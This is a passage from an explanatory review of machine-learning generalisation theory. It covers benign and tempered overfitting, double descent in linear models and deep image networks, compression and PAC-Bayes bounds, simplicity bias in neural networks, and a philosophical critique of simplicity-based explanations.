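The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from absorbing the noise in the weak directions, and it matches the n/m of the calculation above. Overfitting is benign if both terms are small and r₀ is small compared with n. The condition on r₀ keeps the minimum-norm fit from distorting the signal too much. The data must therefore have far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples, and no small group of weak directions can dominate the others.

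With 1,000 examples, and inputs that have variance 1 in 10 directions and 0.0001 in another 100,000, r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 100,000. If b is below 100, k* is 10, and the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The total variance is 20, so r₀ is 20, which is small compared with 1,000. If there were only 1,000 low-variance directions, no k would satisfy the condition, and the noise would add at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the test error.

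If the covariance stays fixed and has infinitely many directions, benign overfitting occurs only for a narrow range of eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of the form 1/(k^α · (ln(k + 1))^β), it occurs only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. A much wider range of eigenvalues allows benign overfitting when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

Bartlett and colleagues say their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes independent components along the principal directions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, so the many weak directions would have to come from the network's features, not the pixels. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks still requires the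 data's dimension to be well above the number of examples.

### What fitting noise costs a deep network

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that fitting noise usually makes image networks moderately less accurate on test data. They classify learning methods by what happens to test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

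Mallinar's group trained a wide residual network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped a share of the training labels and continued until the network fitted all of them. Its error on clean test labels increased with the share of flipped labels, even with larger training sets. The plot of error against that share approached a straight line with a slope of about one, so flipping 10% of the labels added roughly 10 percentage points of error, as it would with nearest-neighbour classification. Networks trained on all ten classes also showed this "tempered" overfitting, in which noisy labels cause a limited increase in error that more data does not remove. When the group stopped training at the best moment, in a task of telling apart two digits from house numbers, test error approached zero as the data grew, even with many wrong labels.

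If test error also rises by one percentage point for each percentage point of wrong labels when noise is low, fitting 0.3% wrong labels would raise it by about 0.3 points. Networks can therefore do well on nearly clean photographs without overfitting benignly in the strict sense. Feldman argued that memorising rare images can even lower test error, but those images have correct labels, so memorising them is not fitting noise.

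For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the kernel to calculate how much fitting noise increases the test error. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α with α greater than 1, the squared test error approaches α · σ² as the training set grows, where σ² is the noise variance. In d dimensions a Laplacian kernel has α = 1 + 1/d, so fitting the noise adds σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. For a Gaussian kernel the error grows without limit. Belkin, Ma and Mandal's good results with Gaussian kernels need not contradict this, because the formula applies to unlimited data in a fixed dimension. In Mallinar's experiments, when the data had more dimensions, the error began to grow only at larger training sets. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

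### Double descent

Double descent is a second fall in test error as a model grows beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit its training data. In the paper that named the effect, Belkin and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer on 10,000 MNIST images, varying the number of random features, N. As N grew, test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve, peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not predict at all, and then fell below the lowest point of the U. The norm of the weights also peaked at N = 10,000.

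Linear regression shows why the peak is there. With as many weights as examples, only one weight vector fits the data. To match the noise along directions in which the training inputs barely vary, it needs very large weights, which distort its predictions elsewhere. Additional features offer other ways to fit the same noise, and the minimum-norm fit uses the one with the smallest weights. For n examples and p independent standard Gaussian features, fitting the noise adds on average

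σ² · p / (n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1

σ² · n / (p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, this gives:

| Features p | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 σ² |
| 90 | 10 σ² |
| 98 | 98 σ² |
| 102 | 100 σ² |
| 110 | 11 σ² |
| 200 | 1.0 σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11 σ² |

These figures include only the error due to noise. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm fit also loses part of the signal, so total error does not always fall below the bottom of the U.

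Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates the effect with a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent. The degree-five polynomial had just enough coefficients to pass through its six points, and it strayed from the true curve. The degree-1,000 polynomial also passes through all the points but stays close to the curve.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for fully trained two-layer networks, with a peak where the number of weights equalled the number of examples times the number of classes. They noted that, by this count, fitting ImageNet might take about a billion weights, so the classical U-shaped curve could still apply there. That estimate is too high for classification, because the right label only needs the highest score, not an exact one. Inception V3 fitted 99.53% of ImageNet's training labels with far fewer than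 a billion weights.

### Double descent in deep image networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in modern networks by training ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 4,000 epochs, without weight decay or dropout. With 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit the training set, and then fell again. Data augmentation and extra label noise, which make the training set harder to fit, both moved the peak towards larger networks.

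To predict where the peak in test error falls, "Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. The paper conjectures that greater complexity can raise test error only when this number is close to the size of the training set. Unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the labels and on training time, so it can account for a peak that moves when labels become noisier.

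The conjecture also covers changes other than width. Longer training increases effective complexity, and the test error of a large network on noisy labels fell, rose and fell again during training. Extra data moves the threshold to larger models. For some convolutional networks near the threshold, training on four times as many CIFAR-10 images did not improve performance, and for some translation models more data made predictions worse. But the conjecture is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues could not say how wide the critical range is, and they chose the cut-off for "nearly zero" training error, 10%, by rule of thumb.

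Label noise strongly affects the height of the peak. Without added noise, ResNet18's error on CIFAR-10 levelled off near the threshold instead of rising, although CIFAR-100 produced a peak even with its original labels. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) offers an explanation based on its finding that bias fell steadily as networks grew, while variance rose and then fell. Their sum peaks only if variance rises enough to outweigh the fall in bias, and label noise increases variance. Nakkiran's group regard noise as a stand-in for any pattern that the model cannot easily express. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, though not for ResNets on CIFAR-100.

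### Earlier sightings and a different count of parameters

Double descent was known before 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989 and to a theoretical analysis by Opper and colleagues soon afterwards. In 2000 Robert Duin published similar curves for real data. The 2020 paper credits Belkin and colleagues with going well beyond these early results, which concerned minimum-norm linear models. It also notes that some methods, such as maximum-margin linear classifiers, showed no peak in the early studies.

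Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis of some double descent plots combines two different ways of adding parameters. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees. They first added leaves to a single tree and then, once it had reached full size, averaged more and more trees. Curth's group varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found no second descent in either case. They could also move or remove the peak in test error by switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different tree size.

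Linear regression changes in a similar way once there are more features than examples. The minimum-norm fit is then equivalent to compressing the features into n principal directions, where n is the number of examples, and fitting one weight to each. Adding features improves the directions but does not increase the number of fitted weights.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective one. Each of these models predicts a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights that the labels receive at input x, the effective number of parameters is

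n · average of ‖s(x)‖² over the inputs

Averaging the labels of the k nearest of n training examples gives each label a weight of 1/k, so the effective number of parameters is n/k. A linear regression that fits the training set exactly predicts each training example from that example's own label alone, so its effective number on the training set is n. If its prediction for each new input weights ten training labels equally, its effective number on new inputs is only n/10. The test errors of trees, boosting and linear regression formed ordinary U-shaped curves when plotted against the effective number on new inputs.

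This reconciles double descent with the classical trade-off for those methods, but the effective number of parameters depends on how the fitted model treats new inputs and cannot be determined from the model's size. The explanation is also consistent with the finding that exact fits can predict well. Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of their analysis.

### Image networks in 2025 and 2026

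Double descent seems to matter little for how developers train large models today. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show it, perhaps because common practices such as early stopping suppress it. Recent laboratory studies use much more extreme conditions. For example, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) trains perceptrons on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, for 100,000 to a million passes through the data at a very small step size. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that mathematicians can calculate the peak in test error exactly for linear and kernel models, but a complete theory for deep networks "remains elusive".

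How much fitting noise harms accuracy also depends on the architecture and on where the noise is. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses a task much like the one Farné and colleagues built from CIFAR-10, with 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled automobiles. Larger deep networks learned nearly all the random labels and still classified new cats and dogs well, while a two-layer convolutional network was less accurate. The test set contained no automobiles, so a network could memorise their labels without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs. Flipped labels spread over all the images, as in Mallinar's experiments, are a harder test. Even after 1,500 passes, the networks in the 2026 paper had not fitted the target values exactly. They classified nearly every training image as labelled, but their squared training error was still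 above zero and falling.

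## Simplicity: whether older theory already explains generalisation

Benign overfitting and double descent both occur in linear models, so neither is unique to deep networks. In 2025 Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argued that theorems from the 1980s and 1990s already explain them, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measure the range of classifiers a network could learn, cannot explain the 2017 results. The theorems he relies on depend instead on how simple the trained classifier is.

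### A flexible model with a mild preference

Wilson contrasts two ways of building assumptions into a model. A restriction bias rules solutions out, for example by allowing only straight lines. A soft inductive bias allows every solution but favours some over others that fit the data equally well. He recommends combining a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions.

His running example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that rises with the power of x:

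penalty = γ · w₁² + γ² · w₂² + γ³ · w₃² + …

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. Suppose a polynomial of degree ten must pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its constant term must then be 0, and its other ten coefficients must add up to 1. If all ten are penalised equally (γ = 1), the fit with the smallest penalty sets each to 0.1 and predicts 0.10 at x = 0.5. With γ = 10, the fit with the smallest penalty has w₁ = 0.9, w₂ = 0.09 and so on, and predicts 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a straight line. The model can express the same functions in both cases, so the predictions differ only because of the penalty.

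With a penalty of this kind, Wilson's polynomial of degree 150 fits both simple and complicated data reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. He argues that if the random-label result calls for a new theory of generalisation, this polynomial does too. In another comparison, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on three problems and at every size of training set. He also argues that a polynomial of intermediate degree does best in a well-known textbook example because all coefficients are penalised equally.

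### The countable-hypothesis bound

The polynomial illustrates the idea, but the formal part of the case rests on a theorem. Before looking at the training data, we give every classifier h that the network can compute a prior probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. We can list the classifiers because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every classifier on the list then satisfies

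test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof takes three steps:

1. For one fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that test error exceeds training error by t or more to e^(−2nt²).
2. We choose a separate t for each classifier, so that this probability equals P(h) · δ. Solving for t gives the square root in the bound.
3. The probability that any classifier at all exceeds its limit is at most the sum of P(h) · δ over the list, which is at most δ. The bound therefore also covers whichever classifier training picks. ∎

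The prior does not have to be correct in any sense. A poor choice makes the bound loose but not false.

To turn this into a statement about simplicity, Wilson gives higher prior probability to classifiers with shorter descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a classifier is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute it, but any compressed file that reproduces the classifier sets an upper limit. For a file of C bits,

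ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C

where the second term pays for marking where the file ends. With 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and a classifier that compresses to 2,000 bits, the bound adds

√((2,000 · 0.693 + 15 + 3) / 100,000) = √0.0140 = 0.12

or 12 percentage points, to the training error. The next table applies the same formula to other sizes.

| Classifier | Size in bits | Added to training error |
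|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 250 bytes | 2,000 | 12 points |
| Compressed to about 700 bytes | 5,700 | 20 points |
| Stores 50,000 random ten-way labels | 166,000 | 107 points |
| Small Inception, 32 bits per weight | 53 million | 1,900 points |

No encoding can reduce the third figure much. There are 10^50,000 equally likely ways to label 50,000 images at random, but fewer than 2ᵏ classifiers have descriptions shorter than k bits. A classifier that fits all the random labels will therefore almost certainly need about 166,000 bits. A network that has learned a rule from photographs may need far fewer, so the bound can differ between true and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' 2021 test requires. But to guarantee a test error of 20%, someone would have to compress the small Inception about 9,000-fold without adding any training errors.

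Partly corrupted labels are a harder case. For a classifier with no training errors, a sharper version of the bound follows from the fact that a classifier with test error ε fits n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Leaving out small terms, it is

test error ≤ 1 − 2^(−C/n)

For fully random labels, C/n is 3.32 bits and the bound is 90%, the same as the error from guessing. If half of the CIFAR-10 labels are redrawn at random, even a code that already contains the correct classes needs about 2.42 bits per label to record the noise. The bound then cannot fall below 81%, although the lowest achievable error on such labels is 45%. So even for a perfectly compressed network that fits these labels, the bound guarantees only somewhat better performance than chance.

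### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the same idea from a single classifier to a randomised one, which draws its weights from a probability distribution Q each time it classifies an image. Q may depend on the training data, but the prior distribution P may not. In a simple form, the bound is

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's, averaged over Q. Zhao describes it as a description length, the penalty for adapting to the data. If Q puts all its probability on one classifier h from a list, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the resulting bound is nearly the countable-hypothesis bound.

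A randomised network can take far fewer bits to describe because its weights need less precision. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly between −1 and 1. If the network works equally well for any value within an interval of length 0.25, Q can spread the weight evenly over that interval, which adds ln 8 nats, or 3 bits, to the KL term. If the weight has to lie within an interval of length 0.001, it adds about 11 bits. A weight whose value makes no difference adds nothing. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small KL term if training has to set few of them precisely.

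Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a PAC-Bayes approach to obtain what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment had prompted the work. Dziugaite and Roy trained perceptrons on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the weights SGD found, they searched for a Gaussian distribution around those weights that minimised the bound. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which do not depend on the data.

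| Hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Test error after SGD | KL term | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | true | 471,000 | 1.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | true | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | true | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units | random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 201,131 | over 100% |

The bound clearly separates true labels from random ones, and a fivefold increase in the number of weights raises it by only 6 points. By comparison, the best known upper limits on these networks' VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

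The bounds are still at least five times too high, since the randomised networks they apply to had a test error of about 3%. The search also did badly on random labels, where the KL term came to about 290,000 bits, although 55,000 random yes-or-no labels contain only 55,000 bits of information. Dziugaite and Roy note that the search should ideally have brought the KL term close to zero instead of fitting these labels. They say they can demonstrate nontrivial generalisation but cannot entirely explain its magnitude, and they leave open whether SGD naturally leads to solutions with so much room around them.

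### Compressing a network for CIFAR-10

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, including Wilson, 2022) later gave a bound for photographs. It showed, with at least 95% confidence, that a model with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The countable-hypothesis bound would give the same figure for a classifier without training errors only if the classifier fitted into about 3,900 bits, which is less than 500 bytes.

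The method confines a network's weights to a subspace with far fewer dimensions and bounds the error of this compressed network. One may object that people use a different network, but Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that recent bounds for language models with billions of weights do not rely on this kind of compression. He also reports that larger networks can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones. These bounds can therefore tighten as networks grow, and they follow the second fall in test error in double descent. He calls why larger networks compress better a "fascinating open question".

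Zhang and Louis question whether a tight bound of this kind explains anything. They argue that a bound that accepts a sizeable training error in exchange for a shorter description may reflect how well the compression scheme works rather than explain why the original network generalises. They also found, on different data sets, that the KL term in these bounds stayed almost flat as the training set size n grew. A flat KL term is not a fault in itself, because a fixed rule should have a description of fixed length. But the bound then falls because of the n in its formula, and the complexity term does not show how learning changes with more data.

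### The corrupted-label curve without a neural network

The 2017 experiment with partly corrupted labels gives similar results without a deep network. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, repeated it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated on the training labels. With the standard kernel they used, the model can fit almost anything but favours smooth functions. They trained one model for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to separate that class from the rest, then assigned each image to the class whose model was most confident. The combined model fitted all the training labels, and its test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, as in 2017.

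They also estimated the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels as a whole. It fell as they altered more labels, both for a Gaussian process on two of the classes and for a residual network, PreResNet-20. The marginal likelihood has a direct link to PAC-Bayes bounds. If Q is the prior restricted to functions that fit every training label, then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1 / marginal likelihood)

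so labels that are improbable under the prior lead to a high bound.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that even a linear classifier, weakly regularised logistic regression, generalised well from true labels and also memorised random ones. Its average margin was about 50% larger with true labels. The marginal likelihood, computed from the training set alone, was highest at the regularisation strength that gave the lowest test loss.

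These experiments are good evidence that a model can fit noise and still generalise without depth, SGD or learned features. They do not show why deep networks generalise so much better. In 2017 a Gaussian kernel on raw CIFAR-10 pixels made about three times as many errors on new images as the small Inception. Wilson accepts that neural networks are distinctive in this respect. A kernel uses a fixed measure of which images are similar, whereas a network learns one from the data, and he writes that it is not entirely clear why networks do this so efficiently.

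### Whether networks prefer simple functions

A short description only helps if networks tend to arrive at classifiers that have one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on a problem small enough to measure directly. A yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs gives an answer for each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability of drawing a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

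The rate of this fall matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is about

2ᴷ · 2^(−K) = 1

up to a constant, which means that simple and complex functions turn up about equally often. If the preference were slightly weaker, say 2^(−0.9K), the product would be 2^(0.1K), and a complexity of 120 would be about a thousand times as likely as a complexity of 20.

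Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by using larger random starting weights in networks with tanh units (a kind of sigmoid). They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit. A learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. Networks with ordinary starting weights predicted simple target functions well. Networks with starting weights eight times as large did significantly worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Both kinds of network failed on very complex targets. A preference for simplicity therefore has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and it helps only when the target is simple.

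They could also predict how complex the trained networks would be without running SGD. After m training examples, the predicted share of networks with complexity K is proportional to

P(K) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

where P(K) is the share among random networks and ε is the error of the best functions with that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in the networks that SGD had trained, with both strong and weak preferences.

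The evidence from images is more limited. On 1,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, fully connected networks with larger starting weights had higher test errors. For MNIST, Mingard and colleagues also checked that random networks with larger weights computed more complex functions. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, a stronger preference for simple functions gave less of an advantage, as it had for complex targets in the small problem. But they could not calculate the full prediction for networks of this size. Peleg and Hein found that larger starting weights can also make SGD stop too early, so the higher error may not come only from the weaker preference for simple functions.

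Mingard and colleagues claim to address only why networks with so much capacity generalise at all. They leave differences in how well networks generalise to be explained by further preferences, including those that SGD may add when networks learn features.

### The objection from philosophy of science

In August 2026 three philosophers, Sterkenburg and colleagues, argued in a preliminary paper that explanations of this kind are incomplete. They accept that trained networks may prefer simple solutions, but say nobody has shown why this preference should lead to good predictions.

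Their first premise is that classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, not of its members. Suppose we write down 1,000 classifiers before seeing any data, each as long and convoluted as we like. With 50,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that none of them has a test error more than about 1 percentage point above its training error. This holds because the class is small, regardless of how complex each classifier is.

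The newer accounts appeal instead to properties of a single model, such as a small norm, a smooth shape or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to generalisation as the classical theory connects the size of a class to it. The countable-hypothesis bound does depend on the description length of one classifier, but it works because there are few short descriptions. If we gave a convoluted classifier a short code name in advance, its bound would be just as favourable. The objection is right on this point, but it also supports part of Wilson's case, because Sterkenburg and colleagues identify his bound as essentially a form of structural risk minimisation. That is a classical method that trades fit against the complexity of a class, so his bound is older theory in the sense he intends.

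The next premise is that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. A classifier that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Counting parameters does not avoid the problem, since the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Wilson answers with the invariance theorem, under which changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. He writes that such a translator would typically take up kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with terabytes of training data.

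That reply works for language models but not for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 images. A one-kilobyte translator would add about 8,000 bits to the 2,000-bit classifier and raise its penalty from 12 points to 26. The choice of language can therefore determine whether the bound is useful, but the bound holds as long as one chooses the language before looking at the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. The link between simplicity and generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the data. Lotfi and colleagues supply that assumption by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simplicity" makes this assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler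 explanations, when it is a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

The best reply is that a bound needs no further assumption that the world is simple. Once someone has fixed a prior, trained a network, compressed it and measured its training error, the guarantee holds for new images from the same source. The successful compression is an observed fact, and the assumption is needed only to explain it. This reply leaves unexplained why training on photographs finds compressible solutions. Zhao likewise writes that classical generalisation theory does not explain why optimisation selects some exact fits over others.

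Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too strong to accept in general and of little use as an explanation. The second is to point to how people collect and organise data, which may leave simple patterns for a network to find. The third is to look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. For the third, they cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who attribute the success of networks on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images. They also cite Teney's group, who found the preferences of ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Wilson expects a general preference for short descriptions to explain more. He cites evidence that even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, have a preference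 that suits tabular data. Experiments are needed to settle whether one preference suits most kinds of data, and this matters more for the explanation than whether the preference should be called "simplicity".

### Where Wilson and Zhang's group disagree

Wilson agrees with Zhang and colleagues on most of the observations, and agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain them. One apparent disagreement comes from how Wilson reads their 2017 paper. He says it presented the result as unique to neural networks, but the paper also included kernel models.

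A second dispute concerns what people knew at the time. The 2016 version of the paper said that nobody had yet found a formal measure under which such models are simple. Wilson replies that Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure and that the bounds had existed for decades. The theorems did exist, but there was no evidence that they gave useful bounds for large trained networks until Dziugaite and Roy computed theirs in 2017. "It never did" is therefore fair as a claim about the mathematics, but it is unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who wrote before that evidence existed. Wilson's complaint about the 2021 version is stronger, because such bounds were available by then and the paper gave PAC-Bayes a single sentence. But he is wrong that the paper's position was unchanged, because the 2021 version dropped the sentence about a formal measure.

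They also disagree about how much the optimiser matters. Zhang and colleagues looked to SGD as a source of implicit regularisation, while Wilson thinks the biases of stochastic optimisers are unlikely to play a major role in generalisation. The experiments with randomly drawn weights have not settled this question for full-sized training sets.

The rest of the dispute is about what counts as explaining generalisation. Wilson considers the behaviour explained once a general theorem covers it and simpler models reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues asked what distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that do not. The small Inception was far more accurate on new images than the perceptrons, although all fitted the training set. A compression bound could reflect that difference if the trained Inception turned out to have a much shorter description, but it would not explain why convolutional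 layers make such a description possible.
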